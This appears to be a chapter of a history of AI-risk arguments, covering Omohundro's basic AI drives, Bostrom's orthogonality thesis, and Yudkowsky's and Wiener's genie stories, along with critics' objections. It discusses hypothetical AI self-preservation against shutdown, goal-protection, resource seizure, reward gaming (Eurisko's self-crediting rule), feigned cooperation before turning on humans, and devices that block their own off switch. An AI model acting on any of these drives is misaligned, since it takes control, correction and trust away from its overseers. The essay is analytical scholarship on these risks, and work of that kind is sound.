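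Omohundro's paper gained mainstream recognition through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, the standard one in the field. The bibliography lists the paper under the name of the workshop. Norvig, then at Google, had sat on a panel with Omohundro and Goertzel in Mountain View in November 2008 (Self-Aware Systems, 2009).

### A complaint about software

Omohundro came to the subject through the problem of software errors. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) begins with a $500 million rocket that blew up 40 seconds after takeoff because a number was too large for the space the program had given it. He had also helped develop a parallel programming language in which about 30 lines of code contained a serious error. Fifteen researchers and students looked at those lines over six months before anyone noticed it. By the best estimates he could find, a million-line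 project takes 5,600 person-months, or about nine working lines per programmer per day.

Omohundro concluded that machines, rather than people, should write all software. A machine should use a model of its own program and of the hardware it runs on, and should prove that the software it writes is correct. He cited a theoretical result by Hutter, an algorithm that comes within a factor of five of the fastest possible program for any well-defined problem, if the problem is large enough.

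This way of arriving at a warning about AI is typical of Silicon Valley, but it comes more from the engineering there than from the counterculture or transhumanism. Omohundro did show the Stanford audience one of Kurzweil's charts, and he was so enthusiastic about nanotechnology that Drexler, who was in the room, told him he was overestimating the devices. His politics fit the Californian Ideology less well. In San Francisco he compared profit-maximising corporations to sociopaths, praised Bhutan for measuring its national happiness, and said that people who weren't technologists should help choose the machines' goals.

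### Why the machine would improve and study itself

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and acts in the world in the way most likely to accomplish it. His definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

Omohundro's first drive is self-improvement, which helps with every later action. In Memphis, he considered two ways of preventing it. Engineers could deny the machine access to its own code, or make it feel revulsion at the thought of changing itself. He thought a capable machine would treat either as a problem to solve. It could build a second machine to do the improved computation, or run a new program on top of the old one without touching the original code. The argument is convincing for a machine that is already very capable, but a weaker machine might not find a way around these barriers, and engineers could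 correct it while it was still weak.

A machine that can change itself also has reason to be careful, because a small mistake that altered its goal would make it act against its present goal from then on. It would therefore study itself in detail before making any changes. It would also want to state its goal clearly. Its programmers may have buried the goal in a complicated algorithm, and its future versions, which will make changes of their own, need to know what to preserve. If it has several goals, such as playing chess and checkers, it needs a utility function to weigh them against each other.

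### The drive from Chicago to New York

Omohundro next argues, in the step critics dispute most, that self-improving machines will come to maximise expected utility, like the rational agent of economics.

Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Chicago, it drives to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. If each leg costs $100, it has spent $300 and is where it started, with every reason by its own lights to set off again. (In San Francisco the cities had been San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley.)

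Inconsistent beliefs cost money in the same way. An agent that gives each of two horses a 60% chance of winning the same race will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each, where a ticket returns a dollar if its horse wins. Whichever of the two wins, the agent has paid $1.20 and gets back $1. Omohundro calls this a vulnerability, his term for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by its own values. The theorem he relies on, which began with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, implies that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximising expected utility.

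The original proofs started from axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept. Omohundro saw that a machine that had evolved in some messy way might not accept them, so he argued from what the machine would lose by violating them. It would have an incentive to find and remove its vulnerabilities, if this didn't take too many resources.

Unlike animals, a self-improving machine could look for its own mistakes before meeting the situations that expose them. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution would correct the mistake only if enough birds lived among shiny bumpers.

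### Protecting the goal

A machine with a utility function has reason to protect it, but Omohundro allows three exceptions. One is a utility function that refers to itself, as in a machine whose goal is for its stored utility function to have the value zero. Another is a function that takes up so much memory that the machine gains by deleting parts it expects never to use.

The third exception, which he credits to Shulman, is more important because it concerns conflict. Suppose a rival can take 100 units from a machine, and taking revenge would use up another 10 and recover nothing. The rival attacks because it knows that a sensible machine won't retaliate. If the machine rewrites its goal to value revenge for its own sake, and can prove this to the rival, the rival may stay away and the machine keeps its 100 units. The change serves the old goal, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also requires.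 But the changed machine may carry out a threat that leaves it worse off by the standard of its original goal.

Omohundro also considered machines that cheat. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize a count of its wins stored in its memory, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number. Eurisko, a program that invented and scored its own rules of thumb, had done something similar by 1983, when Douglas Lenat reported on it. In a passage that Waser (2014) quotes in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Lenat describes a rule that earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code beyond the program's reach.

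Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal as games actually won in the world, so that the program gains nothing by changing the count. This works if engineers can do it, but Eurisko shows that they may not notice they have rewarded the wrong thing until the program exploits it.

### Survival and starlight

The drive to self-protection follows from the goal of winning games, because a robot can't win once somebody switches it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this and could explain it to his friends, but that adults at Omohundro's lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

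The last drive is to acquire resources. Everything a machine does uses some combination of space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work. In San Francisco, Omohundro observed that somebody could set out to build a chess machine and find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because most resources are in space. The machine would also use what it had more efficiently, dividing memory among its programs so that another megabyte would help each of them equally.

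In 2007 Omohundro included a fourth drive, creativity, which he hoped might lead machines to something like music and poetry. His summary of "The Basic AI Drives" doesn't mention it, but he probably hadn't changed his mind, since he kept it in the longer paper, which he revised the same week.

### Whether real machines maximise anything

The most serious objections concern the step from having goals to maximising expected utility. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on LessWrong, calls this a key assumption and counts human beings as evidence against the drives. Omohundro points out that people spend some $8 billion a year on self-improvement, but the critique counters that plenty of people turn down demanding careers or give up some mental sharpness for other pleasures. Omohundro must therefore assume either that superintelligent machines would have different motives from many people,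 or that those people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. He gives no real evidence for either.

Another complaint is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the probabilities of outcomes are known, as they are in roulette, but real agents rarely know them. A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* makes this point but adds that better theorems derive the probabilities from consistency itself. Omohundro had anticipated the problem and also relied on later work by Leonard Savage, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, which covers situations like horse races, where people disagree about the odds.

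A deeper problem is that an agent can avoid the loop without maximising anything. The theorem assumes that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Some agents may have no settled view on how Memphis compares with New York. If such an agent also refuses to go back to anything it has already given up for something better, nobody can draw it into the loop.

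The theorem also implies very little if utility can attach to anything at all. A man who drives round the three cities for ever may like driving, in which case he loses nothing by his own values, and an observer can describe him as a perfect maximiser of time on the road. Omohundro's prediction that a machine will protect itself and gather resources depends on the machine caring about some lasting state of the world, such as the number of games won. Many useful machines would care about such things, but the theorem doesn't prove that a machine will.

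Omohundro later qualified his claim. In a 2011 talk at Monash University in Australia, according to the summary at Self-Aware Systems, he accepted that fully rational minds would need too much computing to run. He instead described limited minds shaped by designers or by evolution, and said they show the basic drives "in many regimes". This is more cautious than his 2008 claim that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

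The forum post *AI agents have contextual utility functions* objects that today's agents, built on large language models, can make and follow plans without becoming obsessed with one goal. This is fair evidence against the picture of a machine with a single obsession, but the argument for self-protection doesn't depend on obsession. A machine with twenty modest goals, each of which requires it to be running, has twenty reasons to avoid being switched off. However, it has no reason to pursue any one of them at all costs, which may make it much easier to persuade.

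### Waser and the villagers

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, accepted most of Omohundro's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. In 2008 he argued that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", which Benson-Tilsen and Soares quote. An attractor is a state that a system drifts towards from many starting points. Waser gave humanity as an example. He argued that any machine with enough foresight would realise that taking things without asking works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Cooperation would then be another thing that helps with nearly every goal.

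Joshua Fox and Shulman answered in 2010 by asking what happens if the machine is too powerful for the villagers to threaten. Suppose trading with people brings a machine 100 units for certain, while robbing them brings 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Trade is better as long as the chance of success is below one in five. A machine that keeps getting stronger will eventually pass that point, and a selfish one would then switch from trading to robbing without any change in its values.

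Omohundro had already thought of a defence for the weaker party, which could scramble its stored energy so that only it could unscramble it, and destroy the key if anybody conquered it. If this cut what a robber could take from 500 units to 50, the stronger party would gain more from trade than from robbery, even if the robbery was certain to succeed. People can't easily protect farmland or their own bodies this way.

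Waser replied that many different minds working together do better than a single enormous one, so sociability wins in the end even if nobody can threaten the machine. This seems weaker than his first argument, because a machine that wanted variety could build different kinds of machines. He conceded that a badly designed intelligence could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, so he wanted designers to give machines moral emotions that the machines can't remove, including a wish not to be without equals. Omohundro's objection to a revulsion against self-improvement would apply to these emotions if they only forbade particular actions, since a machine could get somebody else to act. It would not apply to a machine that cared about how things turned out for others, because getting round that concern would defeat the machine's own purpose.

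### What the formal model proves

In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically, using a model of a universe divided into regions. Both worked at MIRI, which had moved to Berkeley by then, so the best-known argument from Palo Alto got an early formal treatment nearby. They accept that nobody can predict a superintelligent machine's particular moves. But someone playing chess against a very strong program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

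Their simplest example is a universe of slots, each containing a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a slot, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the region where people live, and is indifferent to what happens inside it. Suppose people have ten slots and the rest of the universe has twelve, all 0s. If the agent leaves people alone, the best it can do is burn six of its own slots and turn the other six into 1s. If it burns all ten of theirs, it can turn ten of its own into 1s, then burn one of the last two to convert the other, for a total of eleven, five more than if it had left people alone.

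Caring about people a little doesn't save them. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without outside resources, *v* the score it can reach with resources from the people's region, and *d* the largest difference that the state of that region can make to its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if

*v* > *u* + *d*

then every optimal plan takes resources from the region, provided that the agent can collect them without a lasting loss. In the example *v* is 11 and *u* is 6, so the agent will interfere if *d* is less than 5. Even a larger *d* helps only if the agent's preferences about the region match those of the people in it. An agent that wanted 1s there too would convert or burn nearly every slot, whatever arrangement the inhabitants liked.

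The theorem is weaker than the example because it guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region. An agent that put one solar panel in a desert would satisfy it. To conclude that the agent would strip the region bare, one must also assume that nearly everything there is worth more to it than the resources needed to take it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is true of the Earth, where a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and the living things on it store roughly another hundred million joules.

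The model's agent maximises utility by definition, so the model is no answer to critics who doubt that machines will do so. The agent also knows exactly what each of its actions will do, and its score depends only on the final state of the universe, which excludes anyone who values an activity for itself, like the man who likes driving. The agent isn't part of the universe it acts on, so the model can represent unplugging it only through an artificial rule that takes away its choices. The theorems therefore support Omohundro on resources but not on self-protection, the drive that angered his audiences.

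They also bear on Waser's dispute with him. Since the agent trades only while trade gets it more than force would, Waser is right as long as machines are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the result. One is to give the machine a goal that makes it treat people's surroundings as people would wish, and the other is to build machines that don't maximise. The economist Herbert Simon had suggested in 1956 that an agent could accept any plan that was good enough. But if a robot needs only a 99% chance of winning its chess match, the first good enough plan it finds might be to build another robot that will do anything to win.

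## Nick Bostrom and the orthogonality thesis

Omohundro's argument starts with a machine that already has a goal. A reader can accept his reasoning about chess robots and still doubt that a superintelligence would care about chess, because they expect intelligence to bring wisdom. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom answered that doubt in 2012 with the orthogonality thesis. By then he had been writing about superintelligence for fifteen years, at universities in London, Connecticut and Oxford.

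### Where he published and who reviewed it

In 1997 Bostrom was a doctoral student at the London School of Economics (LSE). An early version of his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), dated 10 December 1997, gives his address as the LSE's philosophy department (Bostrom 1997), though the web copy gives Oxford. He defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the best humans at nearly everything, including "general wisdom".

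Most of the paper estimates when computers will match the brain. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and five bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's method gave 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², about six doublings short of the lower figure and sixteen short of the higher. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. In 2008 he added an estimate that superintelligence had less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

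Bostrom gave the risk one paragraph. He thought that human-level AIs would help build better ones, and he called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would stay harmless. If they could not, he expected development to continue anyway, partly because some people would not mind if machines gradually displaced humans. Moravec was one of those people. In the early version, Bostrom also called the machine an "artilect", de Garis's word, which he later removed.

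The *International Journal of Futures Studies* published the paper in 1998. Bostrom thanks Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg for suggestions but doesn't mention referees. All three were regulars on the Extropians' mailing list, so the readers he names came largely from his own circle.

Bostrom wrote "Existential Risks" (2002) as a lecturer at Yale. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its potential. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence that, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Yudkowsky had discussed a very similar machine the year before. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which describes itself as peer-reviewed. But the journal began as the *Journal of Transhumanism*,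 under an association Bostrom had co-founded, so its referees were likely to be sympathetic to the subject.

By 2003 Bostrom was at Oxford. That year he first made the argument about goals, in a six-page paper called *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003). The International Institute for Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics, a small body run from Ontario, Canada, published it. It is not known whether referees read it. The paper was reprinted in 2009 in *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, an anthology that the philosopher Susan Schneider edited for Wiley-Blackwell.

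Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) received more outside scrutiny than any of these. The established academic journal *Futures* published it in 2003 with a symposium of commentaries, and Bostrom wrote a reply. The article argues that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within fifty years and that philosophers should start thinking about it.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. He was working there when "The Superintelligent Will" appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. Of his papers on the subject, this one has the clearest record of peer review. In it he thanks three anonymous referees, several FHI colleagues, and Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute in Berkeley. The issue's guest editor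 was Vincent Müller, a philosopher who later became one of the paper's main critics.

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the thesis famous. University presses normally send manuscripts to outside readers, and a committee of Oxford academics approves this press's books, though Bostrom was also at Oxford.

### Before the thesis had a name

Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), an essay from his LSE years that he revised until September 1998, listed questions that philosophers might help to answer, including whether anyone could know anything about a superintelligence's motives and whether programmers could make it good.

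Bostrom imagined a machine that fully understands itself and can rewire itself at will. Its designers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. The machine realizes it can give itself the pleasure directly, at full strength and for as long as it likes, so it does that and ignores the physics. Bostrom proposed making solving the problem the goal itself, because rewiring itself would not solve the problem. Ten years later, Omohundro proposed the same remedy for his cheating chess robot.

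The essay also contains an early form of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that a civilisation can have more of whatever it values if it colonises space, and that safety is another reason to expand. His argument came before Yudkowsky's "convergent subgoals" of 2001, but it is about civilisations, and artificial minds appear only as something that might stop the expansion.

At that point his thinking did not yet reflect the orthogonality thesis. He suggested that if there were a sound reason against colonising space, every superintelligence might discover it and either seize power or persuade its government not to colonise. He thought this less implausible than it sounds. But if orthogonality is true, a reason that convinces one superintelligence need not convince another with a different goal. The suggestion works only if the reason is a practical one that holds for nearly every goal,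 such as the danger that self-copying machines sent into space might one day turn on their makers.

Bostrom's view was firmer by 2003. He wrote that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of finding correct answers. He also wrote that its designers would have to choose its original motives, and that its only goal might be completely arbitrary. A machine could therefore know better than anyone what is right and have no motive to do it. This is the core of the later orthogonality thesis, though Bostrom gave hardly any argument for it in 2003.

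### The argument

The 2012 argument has three premises, though Bostrom doesn't number them:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. That skill can serve any final goal.
3. Gaining more of it doesn't by itself force an agent to adopt a different final goal.

The orthogonality thesis follows from these.

The first premise is a definition of intelligence. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a machine can be powerful without being rational in every sense that philosophers use the word.

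The second premise fits the way decision theorists describe agents. In Omohundro's expected-utility formula, a more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities more accurately and considers more actions, but neither improvement affects the scores *U* it gives to outcomes. A designer could replace the score for chess with one for counting the grains of sand on Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples, without changing the rest of the machine.

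Existing machines provide some evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Leike describes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with changes in the game's score as its reward. It reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. The engineers used the same learning algorithm for games with very different aims, and the rewards supplied the aim. But DQN had to learn each game separately, so the experiment shows that a learning method is independent of its goal, not that a mind with broad knowledge of the world would be.

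Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. An opponent can argue that a very intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would necessarily motivate it. Hume's view that beliefs motivate only in combination with desires rules out the second step. The belief that a bridge is unsafe, for example, keeps someone off it only if she also wants to live. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still have counting grains of sand as its goal.

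Many philosophers reject Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action by themselves, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. First, an agent could have a desire strong enough to override any beliefs that do motivate by themselves. Second, a highly intelligent agent might not have those beliefs. Third, engineers might build a system that has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires but still steers the world towards a goal.

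The first argument works against someone who thinks that moral beliefs motivate a little, but not against someone who thinks that fully grasping a moral truth always settles what an agent does. Against the stronger view, Bostrom needs one of the other two arguments. The second fits badly with his earlier work, which required a superintelligence to beat the best humans at nearly everything, including "general wisdom". Such a machine would presumably acquire moral beliefs if there were true ones. In the 2012 paper he says that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain, which in effect drops wisdom from the requirements. The third argument seems the strongest, because it requires only a search procedure and a score.

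Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at FHI, defended a narrower version of the thesis in "General Purpose Intelligence: Arguing the Orthogonality Thesis". He argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical ideals like AIXI and as physical machines. He also argued that if people can build human-level AIs, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. His argument thus covers which AIs people could build as well as which minds are possible, but not which AIs people are likely to build.

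### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom makes minor exceptions for very simple minds and for minds that want to be stupid. He adds that an agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which may itself take some intelligence. He makes a more important concession in a footnote, that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a machine any particular goal, including a good one.

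Bostrom claims that counting sand or calculating the digits of pi would be an easier goal to build into a machine than human values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but less clear for systems that learn from human writing, because their developers can't write either kind of goal in directly. He allows that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though he warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

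People can still make predictions about a superintelligence if the orthogonality thesis is true. If its designers are competent, people can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. Even without knowing its goal, they can expect it to seek things that help with most goals. Bostrom lists five of these: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

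Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little if one copy is destroyed, as long as another with the same goal survives. He allows exceptions, some of which Omohundro had already made, such as a machine that changes its goal so that others will trust its promises. An agent might also want to become compassionate, or change its goals because someone else cares what its goals are. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake.

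Bostrom disagrees with Omohundro about cognitive enhancement. Omohundro argues that machines will remove inconsistent beliefs because a clever bookmaker could exploit them. Bostrom replies that an agent loses little by keeping such beliefs if it never expects to meet such a bookmaker or refuses to bet. Thinking also takes resources, and an agent may stop needing it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expects a very strong desire for more intelligence only in an agent that has a fairly unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

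Technological perfection also depends on who is judging. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons, since the looms improved cloth production but left the weavers worse off. A superintelligence without rivals would probably want self-copying spacecraft, because a single successful launch could give it access to much of the reachable universe.

Bostrom argues that the same reasoning applies to an agent that cares little about the distant future. Suppose a launch 100 million years from now uses resources worth *C* and brings in resources worth *V*, and the agent multiplies the value of everything that far off by a tiny factor *d*. It launches if *dV* is greater than *dC*, which is true whenever *V* is greater than *C*, because *d* reduces both by the same proportion.

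The situation is different if an agent has rivals, because they may already have taken the resources. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands the strategic problems facing an agent that is unsure whether it has competitors. He also warns against trusting a machine because it behaves well. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might help people while that yields the most digits, then destroy them once it expects that to yield more. Fox and Shulman had made the same point against Waser two years earlier, using trade as their example.

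### Two senses of intelligence

Swoboda and colleagues observed in 2025 that critics of AI risk appear often in the media but seldom in academic journals. One exception they name is a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in the philosophy journal *Ratio*. Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument uses one word in two senses.

According to Müller and Cannon, the claim that AI will reach superintelligence and escape human control depends on general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, which includes asking whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis depends on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching goals. If the two claims use "intelligence" in these different senses, they can't be combined into one argument. If they use it in the same sense, Müller and Cannon argue, at least one of them is false, because a generally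 intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, and a machine that can't do so is not generally intelligent.

Müller and Cannon's charge does fit Bostrom's vocabulary. His 1990s definition of superintelligence includes wisdom, but his 2012 definition of intelligence leaves it out. A reader who combines the power in the first definition with the indifference to morality in the second makes the mistake they describe.

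But the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't have to use the broad sense of intelligence. The skill at designing machines that Good described and Chalmers's *G* are both instrumental. So is the ability to do AI research, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues distinguished from broader abilities in 2026. The feedback loops they describe don't require a machine to question its aims.

This leaves the loss of control. A machine that is superb at AI research but helpless at politics might be easy to stop. To overpower people, it would need to plan, persuade and predict what they will do, which requires understanding their goals. But it could understand those goals without sharing them, as a swindler understands what his victim hopes for.

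Even if Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals, it would need some standard to judge them by. If it used its present goals, it would normally keep them, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. If it reflected more loosely, as people do, its goals might change, but nothing guarantees that they would change for the better. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a machine would pursue paperclips for ever, and less reassuring about what it would pursue instead.

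### The moral realist's objection

Reflection would lead to good goals if there were moral facts to discover. Moral realists believe that such facts exist and don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they also motivate whoever understands them, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals may be impossible.

Bostrom replies that a superb planner might lack the faculty for grasping moral facts, but this assumes that the faculty is separate from general intelligence. An opponent can answer that a mind able to discover new physics would discover ethics by the same general abilities. In 2003 Bostrom himself expected superintelligence to be better than people at ethics.

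Even so, the objection requires both moral realism and the claim that understanding a moral fact always motivates one to act on it. Many realists reject that claim, partly because some people seem to know they are doing wrong and don't mind. The moral motivation must also outweigh the machine's other goals. If a machine gives doing right a weight of 1 and making paperclips a weight of 1,000, it will make paperclips when the two conflict.

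A last difficulty for the moral realist is that a machine can learn what people think about morality without learning what is right. A machine that predicts a crowd's outrage at a murder has learned something about the crowd, which is useful for almost any goal. Such a machine could discuss ethics very well, but what it said would not be evidence of its motives.

None of this proves that a superintelligence would be indifferent to morality. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that full understanding brings decisive moral motivation should consider the danger meaningfully lower. But a 70% chance that it doesn't is still worrying, so the orthogonality thesis can support the risk argument without being certain.

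### Who thought of the paperclips

The usual illustration of the thesis is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. People credit the example to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but the encyclopedia entry *paperclip maximizer* on LessWrong, a site Yudkowsky founded, credits Bostrom's 2003 paper.

That paper mentions paperclips twice. Bostrom first describes a superintelligence that has the sole goal of making as many as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers making a big mistake and creating such a machine, which turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

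On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians' list a message about hostile AIs that would devote pure computational intelligence to making an infinite number of paperclips. He remarked that this seems stupid to people only because they judge it by human morals. It is unclear whether this message or Bostrom's paper came first, because Bostrom's volume, also from 2003, is dated only by year, and he may have written the paper months before it came out.

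The wording of Bostrom's paper is also a little uncertain. He calls the version on his website "slightly revised", and one of its references links to an address that MIRI adopted only in 2013, so someone edited the page at least ten years after publication. The changes may have been limited to the references.

We therefore can't tell from the dates who used the paperclip example first. Yudkowsky's mention is the earliest with a firm date, while Bostrom's is the earliest in print and the first to spell out the consequences. They knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, so either could have picked up the example from the other. Both had already written about machines that turn the solar system into computers, so the underlying idea is older than the paperclip example.

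### Bostrom the transhumanist

In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later renamed itself Humanity+. Bostrom also belonged to the Extropians' mailing list. In *FAQ*, a message he sent to that list from the LSE, he explained that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, either by gradually improving their brains or by copying their minds into computers.

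Critics who trace AI risk to transhumanism therefore have a much better case with Bostrom than with Good. They can also point to a message from the mid-1990s in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in January 2023. The message supports what Gebru and Torres say about attitudes in these circles, but no premise of the orthogonality thesis depends on it.

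Transhumanism clearly gave him a reason to want superintelligence soon. In the 2003 paper he hoped that it would end disease and ageing, and he concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. Suppose, with invented figures, that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 30% risk. People face a total risk of 44% if nanotechnology comes first, because they face both dangers, but only 30% if superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger.

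This calculation assumes that waiting doesn't make superintelligence safer. If the extra years cut its risk from 30% to 10%, the total risk for the slower order falls to 28%, and delay becomes the better choice. The argument for haste therefore depends on how quickly safety research can progress, which Bostrom says little about in the paper.

The orthogonality thesis does not depend on transhumanism. Bostrom's argument for it draws on Hume's philosophy and uses an example from Derek Parfit, who taught at Oxford, and a reader with no wish to live forever can accept every step. A transhumanist who expects more intelligent minds to be morally better has more reason to resist it. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom founded with David Pearce, was itself a British project, though the Extropians' mailing list was based in California.

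Transhumanists saw that the thesis also applied to them. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a post on his website, the religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon wrote that the first thing he did when he got Bostrom's book was to compare its chapter on the subject with the 2012 paper. He cared because he thought people's expectations of superintelligence would affect their attempts to become superintelligent themselves. If Bostrom is right, a person who succeeded would be much better at getting what she wants without being any more likely to want the right things.

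## The blogs where value fragility was argued

Bostrom's thesis leaves open how close to ours a machine's goal would have to be for the future to be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could share most of our values and still produce a future with almost nothing good in it. He made this argument in two essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. The earlier one, about wishes, appeared on 24 November 2007, according to MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

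### A wish granted to the letter

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device called the Outcome Pump, which doesn't think or understand English. It contains a tiny time machine that repeatedly resets time until an outcome of the kind its owner has specified occurs.

The owner specifies an outcome by giving each possible future a probability of being reset. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails 1%, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100. In general, a future's chance of happening is proportional to its natural chance times its chance of not being reset.

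The owner holds up a photograph so the device can identify the mother, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the owner presses it is almost certain to be reset. A burning beam falls and kills the owner just as they start to reach for the button.

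Some invented figures illustrate why the device makes the explosion more likely than the rescue. Suppose that without the device, firefighters have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. If every extra ten metres makes a future ten times as likely to escape the reset, the extra 70 metres multiply the explosion's chances by ten million relative to the rescue's. The explosion is then 100,000 times as likely as the rescue.

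The owner could add a rule against explosions, but then the mother might fall out of a window and break her neck. Each new rule leaves other bad futures open. The owner also wants her unburned and not terrified, and would sacrifice the family dog to save her but would not sacrifice another person. People reject the explosion because they foresee that it would kill her, not because they have a stored rule against blowing up buildings. To give the device all these judgments, the owner would have to record an opinion of every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

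Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for most machines. A lift gets people out of buildings every day without any morality, because it can do only a few things. He accordingly exempts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. His conclusion applies to a device that can choose among nearly all possible futures.

### Norbert Wiener in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had used the same kind of story half a century earlier. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official then arrives from the factory where his son works, tells him that the machinery has killed the son, and gives him £200 as consolation.

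Wiener expected similar results from real machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of the country's survival, if the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted. He wrote that people should therefore be quite sure that a machine has "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

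Wiener's article began as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. Nothing in its history connects it to California. Good had said a year before the lecture that the aim people gave the machines mattered most, but Wiener went further and explained how a machine could do harm by carrying out its instructions.

Wiener worried mainly about speed, because people can correct a machine only if they find out in time what it is doing. He compared people who find out too late to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, which Wiener took as a sign that the programmers no longer fully controlled them.

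Yudkowsky adds three points. First, the Outcome Pump's off switch fails even though its owner knows exactly what is going wrong, because the device favours futures in which nobody presses the switch. Second, he explains why people find it so hard to state the purpose they really desire, a difficulty Wiener mostly treats as a matter of taking enough care. Third, he claims in his later essay that leaving out one part of the purpose can make the whole result worthless.

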